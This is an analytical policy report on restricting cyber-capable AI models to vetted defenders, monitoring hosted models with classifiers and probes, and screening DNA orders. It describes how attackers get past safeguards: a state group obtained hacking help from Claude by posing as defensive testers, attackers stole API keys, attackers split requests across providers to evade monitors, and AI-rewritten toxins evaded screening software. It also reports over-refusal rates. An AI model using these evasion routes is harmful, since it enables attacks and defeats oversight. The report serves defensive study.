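Under IAPS's strategy, called differential access, a developer decides who gets its AI for computer security, and on what terms, so that defenders gain more from it than attackers do. IAPS described three approaches, which become stricter as the model's abilities become more dangerous. Under "promote access", for low-risk abilities, the developer offers the model openly and encourages defenders to adopt it. Under "manage access", for medium-risk abilities, it controls who gets the model and gives certain defenders priority. Under "deny by default", for abilities that rival those of a state's own hackers, only a few selected defenders get it. All three give some defenders access, because they can't use the model for defence without it.

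IAPS's *Policy Actions for Enabling Cyber Defense Through Differential Access* lists the steps for deciding on access to a model. The developer tests what the model can do, including what others could build on top of it, and sets a goal, such as giving researchers early access to a tool that finds flaws. It then rates possible recipients on how much other people depend on them and how securely they could use the model. The two ratings often conflict. For example, a water company may serve a million people but have no one who could keep its account secure.

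Glasswing is close to "deny by default". Ee and Kraprayoon (2026), in *Beyond Glasswing*, point out that the 2025 report suggested a small coalition of "keystone defenders" to test and patch software, and named Apple, CrowdStrike and the Linux Foundation as possible members. All three became Glasswing launch partners. The schemes that OpenAI and Anthropic now run for a wider group are closer to "manage access".

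### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 with automated identity checks. Since August it has had two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. Blue relaxes the safeguards on some general models for defensive work such as analysing malicious programs and checking patches. Individuals can apply if they prove their identity and use a physical security key (a small device needed to log in, so a stolen password alone is not enough). Red is for organisations that do penetration testing (breaking into a system with its owner's permission) or write exploits. This tier includes models OpenAI trained specifically for security work.

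The strongest of these, GPT-6 Cyber, came out in November, and OpenAI requires separate approval for it even within Red. Johnson (2026) reported in *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails* that the model wrote working exploits for 948 flaws in the core of the Linux operating system. OpenAI rates the model's hacking ability "Critical" on the company's own scale of danger, above the "High" rating of the previous model, GPT-5.6 Cyber.

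OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes a test of what each access tier unlocks. OpenAI sent its models requests for advanced attack techniques, such as combining several exploits or bypassing a login. The general model GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5 per cent of them with ordinary safeguards and 2.0 per cent with Blue access. GPT-5.6 Cyber, available only through Red, completed 95.0 per cent. Its predecessor had completed 57.3 per cent, and researchers had complained about the refusals.

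A Blue account is therefore hardly more useful to an attacker than an ordinary one, at least for requests of this kind. It is also less useful to defenders than they might expect from its name, because Blue users still face the ordinary safeguards on OpenAI's strongest general models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra.

### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic takes a different approach in its Cyber Verification Program, which it expanded on 6 October. Every tier gives access to the strongest models, including Claude Mythos, and the tiers differ in how much the safeguards block.

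Anthropic's public models refuse most security work for users outside the programme. According to SecurityWeek, anyone may use Claude Opus 5 to search source code for flaws, but its safeguards block penetration testing, exploit writing and searches of compiled programs, the form in which companies usually sell software. This favours software owners, who have the source code of their own programs, but does little for open-source projects, whose code attackers can read too.

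The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) gives the results of a test in which Claude Opus 5.5 attempted 50 tasks from CyScenarioBench, a set of simulated security scenarios. The table combines these results with the programme's rules.

| Tier | Work it allows | Who can apply | Default user limit | Tasks blocked, out of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Reviewing code, patching known flaws | Anyone | None | 50 |
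| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | None | 46 |
| Red Team Access | Penetration testing, exploit writing | Organisations | 75 | 0 |
| Specialized Access | Attack tests on systems such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | Not published |

The model completed 34 of the 50 tasks with Red Team Access, the same number as with no safeguards, and at most four with Defense Access.

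Applicants also need more evidence at each higher tier. According to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, a researcher who wants Defense Access must prove their identity and describe their work, and should hear back within two days. A testing firm that wants Red Team Access needs evidence such as a professional accreditation or a recent CVE in its name. A small firm with neither must have existed for a year, employ at least two certified testers and show a recent contract, report or client reference. Anthropic reviews every Specialized application together with the US government, and is moving existing Glasswing members into that tier. All tiers prohibit extortion, mass destruction of data and attacks that knock a service offline.

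### What the test shows about vetting

Anthropic said that such results gave it confidence that it could offer these abilities safely to more defenders. The results support that claim for Defense Access, where mistakes in vetting matter less because a criminal who lied their way in would find nearly all of these tasks blocked. They suggest almost the opposite for Red Team Access, because the safeguards there blocked nothing and the model failed 16 tasks only because they were too hard for it. That tier's safety therefore has to come from choosing the right people, securing their accounts and monitoring what they do.

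Better classifiers would only partly solve this. A penetration tester and a criminal hacker may type the same commands, and the model cannot verify which of them has the network owner's permission. In 2025 a Chinese state-sponsored group got Claude to do most of the work in an espionage campaign by telling it that the job was defensive testing. Vetting replaces the user's word with evidence from outside the conversation, such as a company register or a record of past work.

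The test does not measure how often Defense Access blocks honest defenders, so a tier could score well by blocking everything. Anthropic warns that approved users will still have some requests wrongly refused. A fairer test would add 50 purely defensive tasks and count how many the model completes in each tier.

Vetting can admit criminals and reject honest defenders. Suppose 10,000 people apply, of whom 100 are criminals, and the check catches 95 per cent of the criminals but also rejects 10 per cent of the honest applicants. Five criminals get in, and 990 defenders are left without the model. A stricter check that catches 99 per cent of the criminals but rejects 30 per cent of the honest applicants admits one criminal and turns away 2,970 defenders. The stricter check is better if one exploit can do enormous damage, but worse if most of the rejected defenders would have protected a hospital.

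### When someone steals a vetted account

An attacker who cannot pass the check can try to take over the account of someone who has. Suppose each account has a chance p of falling into the wrong hands in a given month. With n accounts, the chance that at least one does is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

Suppose each account has a one in 100,000 chance of being stolen in a given month. If 200 organisations each fill the 25 places of Specialized Access, there are 5,000 accounts, and the chance that at least one is stolen that month is about 5 per cent. If 1,000 organisations each fill the 75 places of Red Team Access, there are 75,000 accounts, and the chance rises to about 53 per cent. A provider that opens the programme to 15 times as many users must cut each account's chance of theft by a factor of about 15 to keep the overall risk the same.

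Both companies seem to understand this. Anthropic requires Red Team organisations to have phishing-resistant logins, devices they control and background checks on staff. However, applicants only have to attest to these protections, and a firm that wants access has a reason to overstate them. OpenAI accepts requests to GPT-6 Cyber only from approved network addresses, so a thief would usually have to get inside the customer's network as well.

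Defenders lose some privacy when a provider monitors their accounts. In autumn 2026 OpenAI told Daybreak Blue members that it would use data from sessions on personal accounts to improve its models, even if they had chosen not to share it. Some members feared that their work would train a competitor. Johnson reports that OpenAI then said members could still opt out of training and that it would use the data only to prevent abuse. Some such use is hard to avoid, because a provider that can't see any account activity can't notice a stolen account. But security researchers handle their clients' secrets, so they need to know the terms before they begin.

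### Toner's argument for a delay well used

All this effort only delays the spread of a dangerous ability. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, explains why in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. She was responding to a paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that proposed keeping dangerous AI from terrorists by tracking chips, guarding model weights and building safeguards into models.

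Toner accepts that AI may soon help people commit terrible attacks and that society is not ready. But she objects to controls meant to stop people from getting a particular ability, such as hacking a power grid. A government can watch the most advanced models by concentrating on a few enormous computing centres, because the leading models always need them. Any given ability, however, becomes cheaper to obtain every year, so controls on it would become both more intrusive and less effective. She compares this to a world in which a nuclear weapon needs less and less uranium, until inspectors have to watch anyone with a large garden because ordinary soil contains traces of it.

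She still supports modest restrictions on release, because they lengthen what she calls the "adaptation buffer", the time between the first model having an ability and that ability becoming widely available. During this time, society knows what is coming and can prepare. She supports tests that reveal a dangerous ability early for the same reason. For computer security, she suggests training the operators of critical infrastructure, building the best models into widely used defensive products and planning how the economy would recover from a major attack.

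The argument against permanent control is persuasive, and vetted access fits it well as a way to gain time. But the plan needs a long enough buffer to do the work, and Toner concedes that the buffer may be too short, or that someone may discover a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking.

### How long was the head start in 2026?

Toner wrote about gaps of months or years. In computer security, the measured gaps are now at the short end of that range. In July, AISI estimated a lag of four to seven months for the best open-weight models, while Ee and Kraprayoon, using earlier trends, estimated about eight months.

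The lag also depends on the task. The Chinese model Kimi K3 first completed AISI's simulated network attack about three months after Claude Mythos Preview did. But its average progress through the attack was close to Claude Opus 4.6's, which was released in February, and this suggests a lag of about five months. The lag was even longer for writing difficult exploits.

The Chinese model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash also came close to Claude Opus 5 in a private test from late November, solving 21 of 100 exercises to Claude's 22 (BB Arena, *Which AI models can find and prove real vulnerabilities?*). This is weak evidence that the gap is closing, because Claude Opus 5 was no longer Anthropic's best model and its safeguards may have lowered its score.

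A reasonable estimate for 2026 is therefore four to seven months for most attacks, perhaps three for attacks on weak networks and more than seven for the hardest exploits. Once an open-weight model catches up, its safeguards offer little protection. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) reports the results of sending models 1,849 prompts that asked for help with computer crime. The leading open-weight model gave harmful answers to 44 per cent of them. Every leading closed model did so for under 16 per cent, and the best two for under 1 per cent.

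The head start that a particular defender gets is shorter than the lag, because it begins only when that defender receives the model:

head start = lag − wait for access.

Glasswing's launch partners had about 16 weeks to prepare before 27 July, the planned release date of Kimi K3's weights. Organisations that joined in early June had about eight weeks, and those that waited for the new tiers in October had no time to prepare for attacks on weak networks. Even urgent patches typically take three months to install, so a launch partner that wanted its customers safe by the end of July had about three weeks to find and repair the flaws. Deciding on applications within two days therefore matters a lot.

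### Small organisations and excluded countries

Organisations with the least time often have the most to fear. Ee and Kraprayoon observe that Glasswing's launch partners were at the leading edge of the software industry, while hospitals, water companies and port authorities were far behind. For a while, members also found it hard to share their findings. In May, US congressman Josh Gottheimer wrote to Anthropic that no contract should stop a member from warning others of an urgent danger. Quartz (2026) reported that the company had changed its rules to let members share key information outside the programme.

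OpenAI tries to reach small organisations through firms that already protect them. Its *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) lists partners such as Accenture, Sophos and Cloudflare, which use the models on behalf of customers who do not have access themselves. Anthropic permits similar services after a separate approval. This works well for hospitals that already pay a security company, but it does not help those that cannot afford one.

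Countries face a similar problem on a larger scale. Glasswing's first members were mostly large American firms. The June expansion added Samsung, SK Telecom, NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, among others, and OpenAI has said it will extend access to democratic allies over time. A hospital in a country that neither company counts as an ally runs much of the same software and faces many of the same criminals. It benefits when Microsoft repairs Windows, but it cannot use the strongest models to find flaws in programs that only its own country uses.

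Even users in allied countries can suddenly lose access. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes how the US Commerce Department in June required Anthropic to obtain a licence before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person, including foreigners living in the United States. Anthropic could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone. Businesses and governments in allied countries had no warning and no right to compensation under their contracts.

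Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that such countries negotiate guarantees of access, pool their computing power and keep open-weight models as a fallback. The fallback is sensible, because nobody can switch off a model that a government runs on its own machines. But it complicates vetting, because better open-weight models protect excluded defenders from being cut off while also giving attackers the same abilities sooner. Woodward and Rogoyski also think the danger lies mostly in the future, since ordinary lapses such as unpatched systems and default passwords still explain most break-ins. A ministry should probably fix those before it worries about losing access to Claude Mythos.

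### Companies that choose the defenders

Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) raises a different objection, that two private companies now decide which security firms get the best tools. Organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. Selective access also lets the companies earn money from models they consider too dangerous to sell openly, which gives them a commercial reason to call a model dangerous and to approve large customers.

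Published criteria help because applicants can now see what Red Team Access requires, and OpenAI states that buying its products does not guarantee approval. But a firm that Anthropic rejects can only reapply to Anthropic, after seven days, and Anthropic may narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies. Providers need to be able to withdraw access quickly to stop a stolen account, but no independent body can review the decision afterwards. The US government's role in Specialized Access provides some outside check, though hardly a neutral one for a foreign applicant.

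### From restricting access to distributing it

Some of these objections are weaker if the restrictions are brief and the companies use the time to get defences to everyone else. OpenAI argued for this in April, soon after Glasswing began, in *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026). It criticised limiting strong models to a very small number of partners, since attackers would not wait, and proposed "controlled acceleration", in which many vetted defenders get access, with stricter checks for more powerful models. OpenAI was competing with Anthropic for the same customers, but the argument does not depend on its motives.

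Ee and Kraprayoon agree that access should widen but add that access alone achieves little. They compare restrictions to a lockdown, which saves lives only if people use the time to make and deliver a vaccine. China kept COVID-19 out for two years, but its vaccines were too weak and too few of its elderly received them, so it suffered a wave of deaths when it reopened. Ee and Kraprayoon want governments to run the equivalent of Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that hurried COVID-19 vaccines into use.

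First, governments would prioritise services such as power and water, and the suppliers that many of them share. Next, developers and operators would turn general models into tools that work in a hospital or a water plant, and test them on simulated copies of the real systems. An American health research agency is already spending over $40 million on this work for hospitals. Finally, engineers would install the tools on site, because a small utility cannot hire its own engineers to do this. Anthropic adopted part of this plan in October, when it began sending engineers to operators of critical infrastructure. Anthropic (2026) admitted then that Glasswing had uncovered many flaws but had not yet reduced the risk enough.

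When a company should relax its restrictions depends on what attackers can get elsewhere. Let B be the damage that defenders could prevent each month with wider access, H the damage that attackers could do with it, and u the share of that damage they could not do with some other model. Wider access is worthwhile when

B > u × H.

Suppose B is $20 million and H is $100 million. While attackers have no alternative, u is 1 and the company should keep the model restricted. Once open-weight models can do more than 80 per cent of the same damage, u falls below 0.2 and the restriction does more harm than good, even though the model is just as dangerous. Nobody has measured these quantities, but tests like AISI's of Kimi K3 indicate how fast u is falling. They suggest a company should plan the wider release on the day it announces the restricted one, because vetting and installation take months.

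More organisations can benefit from the strongest models without each having a vetted account. A security company with 75 approved users could protect 2,000 small clients, which adds far fewer accounts to steal than giving each client its own. But an intruder who took over the company might reach all 2,000 clients at once, so the company should face stricter checks than a firm that tests only its own network.

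## Monitoring hosted models for misuse

Most people who use hosted models never go through vetting, and a thief can take over a vetted user's account. Providers therefore also monitor how people use their models, usually with classifiers that check both requests and answers. When a classifier flags something, the provider can block the answer, close the account or ask staff to investigate. Running these classifiers takes inference compute, so monitoring is one of the most direct ways to use compute for defence against misuse.

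### Detection against refusal

Barak argues in *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* that detecting misuse matters more than preventing it. He recalls that his former colleague Butler Lampson used to say that an alarm protects a house from burglars better than a lock does. If a model refuses to help someone who seriously wants to build a biological weapon, they will try published information, other people or a less direct question. Refusal also works badly for dual-use questions. If 90 of every 100 people who ask something about biology mean well, refusing everyone denies help to 90 people in order to stop ten. A provider that answers them and monitors their use can see what each person does next.

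His main argument is about repeated attempts. An attacker who faces only refusals can keep trying and needs to succeed once, whereas an attacker who faces a monitor must escape notice every time. Suppose a model refuses 95 per cent of harmful requests and an attacker makes 50. The chance that at least one gets an answer is

1 − 0.95^50 ≈ 92%.

Suppose instead that the model answers every request, but a monitor detects 5 per cent of the harmful ones. The chance that it detects at least one of the 50 is also 92 per cent. A monitor that misses most harmful requests can therefore still catch a persistent attacker who would eventually get past a good filter.

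This comparison overstates the advantage of detection, because one answer is seldom enough to do great harm. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) treats a complex scientific process as a series of steps, each of which needs its own answer. If an attacker has a 60 per cent chance of getting a detailed answer at each step, the chance of getting all ten in a ten-step process is about 0.6 per cent. The chance that a refusal will stop the attacker therefore also grows with each step. Refusals work immediately, whereas detection takes time. An attacker who needs months to grow a pathogen leaves plenty of time for detection, but one who can empty a database in an afternoon leaves very little.

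### Training a classifier from written rules

Constitutional Classifiers, developed by Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic, are the best-documented system for monitoring a hosted model. They are named after their "constitution", a plain-language list of what the model may and may not help with. On chemical weapons, for example, the model may explain high-school chemistry but not how to purify restricted chemicals.

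A model without safety training turns the list into training data by writing requests and answers of both kinds. Other programs then translate and reword them, and add attempts to trick the model. Anthropic trains two classifiers on the results. One reads the user's request, and the other reads the answer while the main model is still writing it. After each token, the second classifier estimates whether the whole answer will be harmful, and it can stop the answer before it is finished. When a new danger appears, staff can edit the list and generate new examples without waiting for real cases.

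Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that would get detailed answers to ten forbidden questions about weapons. About 183 actively took part and together spent more than 3,000 hours, but none succeeded. However, the prototype also refused about 44 per cent of ordinary requests, too many for practical use.

Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical version for chemical weapons. It cut the success rate of automatically generated jailbreaks from 86 per cent to under 5 per cent, while refusing an extra 0.38 per cent of ordinary conversations and adding 23.7 per cent to the compute needed to run the model. The human testers had attacked only the prototype, so the best evidence that the method resists attack comes from a different system than the best evidence that it is practical to run. Anthropic has since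 acknowledged that a bug bounty produced one universal jailbreak.

### How the cost fell

A provider with a thin profit margin would hesitate to spend nearly a quarter more on every answer. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reduced this cost in stages, but its first change raised it. The 2025 classifiers judged requests and answers separately, although either can look harmless on its own. A single "exchange" classifier that reads both together roughly halved the rate of serious failures, but needed 50% more compute.

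The next version used two classifiers in sequence. A small one read all traffic and passed about 10 per cent of it to a larger one, which decided whether to refuse the request. The small classifier could raise many false alarms without disrupting users, because it never refused requests.

The last change made the first reading almost free. While a model writes, it computes a large set of internal numbers, called activations, for every token. A linear probe reuses them. It multiplies each activation a by a weight w that it learned in training, and adds up the results:

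score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + b,

where b is a constant. A high score over a run of tokens suggests that the exchange is harmful. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that on one open-weight Google model a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token. Even a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion, over 20,000 times as many. In the final system the probe passes about 5.5 per cent of traffic to a larger classifier, and the decision rests on a weighted average of their two scores.

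| System | Compute, compared with the first row | Serious failures per million attempts to break it | Ordinary requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for request and answer | 100% | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One exchange classifier | 150% | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then large | 27.8% | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then large classifier | 3.5% | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The fall in compute is large and convincing. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final system uses roughly 1 per cent of the compute needed to run Claude Opus 4. The gain in strength is less certain, because the table's last row is based on a single serious failure in about 198,000 attempts. If the final system were no better than the first, testers would still have found one failure or none about 12 per cent of the time. Anthropic also reports that refusals of harmless requests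 fell by 87 per cent, but that is relative to the 2025 version's rate of 0.38 per cent. Relative to the first row of the table, they fell by about a third.

Google does something similar for its Gemini models. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces the idea to a 2001 method of finding objects in pictures, in which a fast test ruled out nearly everything before a slower one checked the rest. According to *Exstill* (2026), Google's probe passes about 8 per cent of traffic to a larger model, and the two together perform better than the larger model alone at about a fiftieth of the cost.

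### Rare misuse and false alarms

Screening in stages also deals with the large number of false alarms that a single classifier, even an accurate one, produces when harmful conversations are rare. Suppose 100 of 10 million conversations with a model are harmful, and a classifier catches 90 per cent of the harmful ones but wrongly marks 0.1 per cent of the rest. It marks 90 harmful conversations and about 10,000 harmless ones, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real. At ten minutes each, staff would need nearly 1,700 hours to read all the marked conversations.

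A second model can then read only the conversations the first one marked. Even if it uses ten times as much compute per conversation, it adds only about 1 per cent to the compute used for monitoring, because the marked conversations are about 0.1 per cent of the total. If it keeps 90 per cent of the true alarms and 1 per cent of the false ones, 81 true and about 100 false alarms remain, which staff can read in about 30 hours.

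The second model cannot catch the ten harmful conversations that the first one missed. A provider could make the first classifier more sensitive, so that it catches 99 per cent of harmful conversations but wrongly marks 1 per cent of the others. After the second model checks the marked conversations, 89 true alarms and about 1,000 false ones remain. The provider finds eight more harmful conversations, but staff have to read about 900 more harmless ones. Barak is right that a monitor can use a lower threshold than a filter, since a false alarm doesn't interrupt the user. In this example, the number of people available to read the alarms limits how low the threshold can go.

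The arithmetic also assumes that the second model does not make the same mistakes as the first. If both flag the same innocent chemistry questions, far more than 1 per cent of the false alarms will remain. Cunningham and colleagues found less overlap between the outputs of a probe and a separate classifier than between those of two separate classifiers, which is a good reason to combine the two types.

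### Could monitoring cost more than answering?

Barak suggested that monitoring might need more compute than the work it monitors, whereas Anthropic's figure is an overhead of only 1 per cent. But that figure is for recognising a few kinds of weapon within one exchange. Monitoring an agent that works for days is harder, because each step may look harmless until someone reads it alongside the others.

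*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) breaks down the cost of a monitor that is itself a language model:

cost = tokens read × price of reading + tokens written × price of writing.

How much a monitor reads depends on its design. If an agent's record has 100 messages of 1,000 tokens each, a monitor that reads each message once reads 100,000 tokens, while one that rereads the whole record after every new message reads about 5 million. Storing the results of earlier reading avoids much of the repeated computation, but a monitor that looks for patterns over a long task will still use far more compute than a probe.

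OpenAI now monitors all work in which customers' copies of GPT-6 Astra use tools, and says this has a "significant compute cost". The system looks for bad behaviour by the model rather than by its users, but it has to read the same kind of record as a system that looks for misuse. Barak's prediction therefore looks wrong for short questions, and it is still unclear whether it holds for agents.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

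The best public example of detection is from mid-September 2025, when Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in its coding tool, Claude Code. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the activity to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group was trying to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group's operators chose the targets and approved the main steps, and Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, from surveying networks to sorting stolen data.

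Refusal had not stopped the campaign, because the operators falsely presented it as defensive testing and gave Claude small tasks that looked legitimate individually. Their sustained activity exposed them. At the peak, they sent Claude thousands of requests, often several a second.

Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that studies dangerous abilities, told a U.S. House of Representatives hearing under oath in December 2025 that Anthropic detected the campaign within two weeks of the first attack it could confirm. One of its automated systems, which include classifiers for hacking, raised an alarm, and people began to investigate at once. Over the next ten days they closed accounts as they identified them, warned affected organisations, worked with the authorities and passed technical clues to other AI companies. The campaign may therefore have lasted more than three weeks, though with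 fewer accounts towards the end.

A congressman asked why detection had taken two weeks. Graham replied that the group had disguised the work as harmless tasks and hidden where its traffic came from. LaCasse adds in *US House subcommittees explore cybersecurity implications of AI, quantum computing* that Anthropic would have flagged the activity earlier if it had known the users were in China.

Anthropic banned the group's accounts, but a handful of break-ins had already succeeded. The attackers had taken data, and there is evidence that they handed their access to other teams. Closing an account does not remove an intruder from a victim's network, so the warnings to victims may have mattered more than the bans. Most of the other attempts failed, but Anthropic has not separated those that the bans cut short from those that would have failed anyway. Claude's errors also hindered the attackers,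 since it sometimes reported passwords that did not work.

The case supports Barak's argument about persistence. It also shows the risk of relying on detection alone, since several break-ins succeeded before anyone noticed.

### Faster attacks and stolen keys in 2026

Two weeks would be far too slow for many of the attacks that followed, and only an automatic block could have stopped some of them in time. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, found that lone activists and criminal gangs had adopted the method the Chinese group used in 2025. One gang went from first access to a software company to stealing data in bulk within hours. In another case, an attacker used one stolen login token to gain full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours.

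Attackers had also begun to steal API keys, the passwords that let a company's programs use a hosted model. Anthropic found that a stolen key gives a criminal free compute and cover, because the activity appears to belong to the key's owner. Members of one gang used a victim's key for about three weeks, and a French-speaking activist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys. Identity checks do not reveal such a theft, so monitoring has to detect unusual activity, such as a retailer's account starting to scan other companies' networks.

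In some of the cases, what a provider can see is more valuable because victims get less warning. A Russian espionage group used AI agents to track whether security products recognised its malware and to rebuild any that was detected. The rebuilt malware is less likely to trigger victims' antivirus software, but the group used Claude to rebuild it, so evidence of the work passed through Anthropic's systems.

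Anthropic found no misuse of its strongest models, Fable and Mythos, apart from one attempt to train another model on their answers. This is encouraging evidence for the stricter safeguards on these models, but it is limited because a provider can count only the misuse it detects.

### What one provider cannot see

Nobody monitors an open-weight model running on a private machine. At the same U.S. House of Representatives hearing, Michael Coates, who invests in security companies, warned that American safeguards would lose their effect if China could build equally capable models. Monitoring still covers the newest abilities during the months before open-weight models catch up, and it gives early warning of how attackers will use those abilities later. But closing an account may push the user towards a model that nobody monitors. If the user's project is slow and very dangerous, the provider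 may do better to alert the police first and close the account when they are ready, provided the model gives no real help in the meantime.

Attackers can also divide their work between providers. Suppose each provider's monitor has a 5 per cent chance of flagging a harmful request, and the provider investigates an account after three flags. An attacker who sends 50 harmful requests to one provider has about a 46 per cent chance of triggering an investigation. If the attacker sends ten to each of five providers, the chance that any of them investigates falls to about 6 per cent. The monitors are equally good, but each provider receives only a fifth of the requests and is unlikely to reach three flags.

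Providers could respond by sharing what they find. If the five in the example pooled their alarms and could tell that the accounts belonged to one person, the chance would return to 46 per cent. Anthropic already has agreements to exchange technical clues with other developers, and Graham asked Congress for stronger channels between companies and the government. Sharing works best once somebody has noticed an attack, because the others then know what to look for. It is less useful for detecting an attack when each provider has seen only a small part of it, unless providers exchange information about customers whom nobody yet has good reason to suspect.

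### Privacy

That kind of exchange would worry people who have done nothing wrong, because users tell AI models about their illnesses, their marriages and their employers' secrets. Barak sees an inherent tension between monitoring and privacy, and warns that once AI is part of most human interactions, governments will find it much easier to watch and control people.

Monitoring in stages reduces one part of the problem, because staff read fewer harmless conversations: about 100 instead of 10,000 in the example of 10 million. A probe that produces a score and keeps no record is also less intrusive than an employee with access to the text. But a program still reads everything, and its owner can change what it looks for. Anthropic can adapt its classifiers to a new threat by editing a list of rules, which Sharma and colleagues consider an advantage. A government that controlled the list could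 just as easily add a rule to flag criticism of its leaders.

The fear has some basis in current practice. In a written statement for the House hearing, Representative Delia Ramirez accused the Department of Homeland Security of using AI to review social media on a previously impossible scale. Anthropic's 2026 cases include people who used Claude to build systems to identify and monitor dissidents.

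Barak suggests that models running on people's own devices might protect both privacy and security. They would protect privacy, but providers could not observe them, so they would be as hard to monitor as open-weight models. The idea makes most sense for weaker models, which can handle a diary or a medical question but are not much use to an attacker. Providers could then monitor only their strongest models, and only for a short, published list of dangers. Such a list is easier to write for chemical weapons than for hacking, because vetted testers have permission to make many of the same hacking requests as criminals. Outside auditors could check that the list has not grown and count how often staff read conversations that turn out to be harmless.

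## Screening DNA orders and funding biological defence

Someone who gets dangerous biological advice from an AI model, whether by evading a provider's classifiers or by running an open-weight model, still has to make something in a laboratory. Suppliers can refuse to sell the materials, an opportunity defenders seldom have in computer security. But while a software company can repair a flaw by sending out code, defenders against biological attacks have to manufacture and deliver air filters, masks and vaccines, and test the vaccines on people first.

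Design took very little of the time needed to develop the COVID-19 vaccines. Scientists published the virus's genome on 11 January 2020, and Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health settled the design of their vaccine two days later. US regulators authorised it on 18 December, 342 days after the genome appeared, and some American adults could not get a dose until April 2021. An AI that produced the same design instantly would have saved two days. AI could save more time by choosing candidates that are less likely to fail in trials, but testing and manufacturing before an outbreak begins saves the most.

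### AI-designed proteins and the screening software

Laboratories usually order the genes they need from companies that build DNA to specification. Many of these companies screen each order with software that compares it with known sequences from dangerous pathogens and toxins, and staff investigate any match. The software works well on ordinary sequences. *Inter-tool analysis of a NIST dataset* (Laird, Flyangolts and colleagues, 2025) reports a blind test by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in which every tool detected more than 95 per cent of the dangerous sequences.

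The software's weakness is that it looks for resemblance to known dangerous sequences. A gene contains the instructions for making a protein, a chain of small molecules that folds into a particular shape. Different chains can fold into similar shapes, so AI design tools can change a protein's chain while keeping its shape similar.

In 2023 Bruce Wittmann and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft began testing whether rewritten toxins would get past screening software. They and their co-authors published the results in *Science* in October 2025. They used freely available design tools to generate about 76,000 variants of 72 harmful proteins, then submitted the corresponding DNA sequences to the software. According to Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards*, the software flagged nearly all the original proteins but missed many of the variants. Ticong (2025), in *‘Up to 100%’ of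 AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens*, reports that one product flagged only about 23 per cent of the variants. The team made none of the proteins, so it could not tell how many variants would be harmful.

The researchers then followed the emergency procedures used in computer security. They privately told the software's makers about the problem and helped them write an update, which reached DNA companies around the world before the study came out. The work took ten months, according to Microsoft's *Researchers find — and help fix — a hidden biosecurity threat*.

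After the update, average detection rose to 72 per cent of all the variants and to about 97 per cent of those the team judged most likely to keep working. The second figure matters more, because a toxin that no longer works is harmless even if the software misses it.

Ten months is longer than the head start defenders usually get in computer security, but such delays have been less risky in biology so far. James Diggans of the DNA manufacturer Twist Bioscience told reporters that "close to zero" people had tried to order malicious proteins. That is reassuring about the past, but it also means that nobody has tested the updated software against a real attacker.

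### How well the update has held

Later research is mostly encouraging. Another team made AI-rewritten versions of harmless proteins in the laboratory and found signs that current design tools may not be good enough to produce a protein that both works and escapes the updated screening software. *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026) cites this result and adds a harder test of four updated tools, using about 5,500 of the designs. Two did well without further changes. Of the others, one missed too many dangerous designs and one raised too many false alarms, but newer versions of both did better.

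All four tools still depend on a protein's resemblance to natural ones, so they would become ineffective if a future AI could design working proteins that look almost nothing like those. Wittmann and colleagues think current models are largely incapable of this, but the obvious replacement, software that predicts what a protein does, is not ready for use. Defence has kept pace in this case, but will continue to do so only if that software is ready before the better design tools are.

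Another approach is to mark AI designs at the source. NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* describes SynthID Bio, a prototype from Google DeepMind that puts a hidden watermark in AI-generated proteins without impairing their function. A DNA company could then tell where a design came from. This helps only with design tools whose makers add the watermark, so it can supplement screening but not replace it.

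Wittmann and colleagues also kept their detailed data out of the published papers. Researchers who want the data must apply to IBBIS, a biosecurity organisation in Geneva. Unlike an open-source patch, this repair therefore gives attackers little to study. This secrecy is practical because a few companies make most of the screening software, and they could all join the project.

### Where the law requires screening

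The update protects only orders that a company screens. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson et al., 2026) found that only 69 of more than 700 known DNA providers have screening that outsiders can identify. The share of orders screened is probably much higher, since most of the large companies screen. But a company with a screening system may not use it well. In one test, nearly all the providers tested, including most of those in the industry's screening consortium, filled an order they should have questioned.

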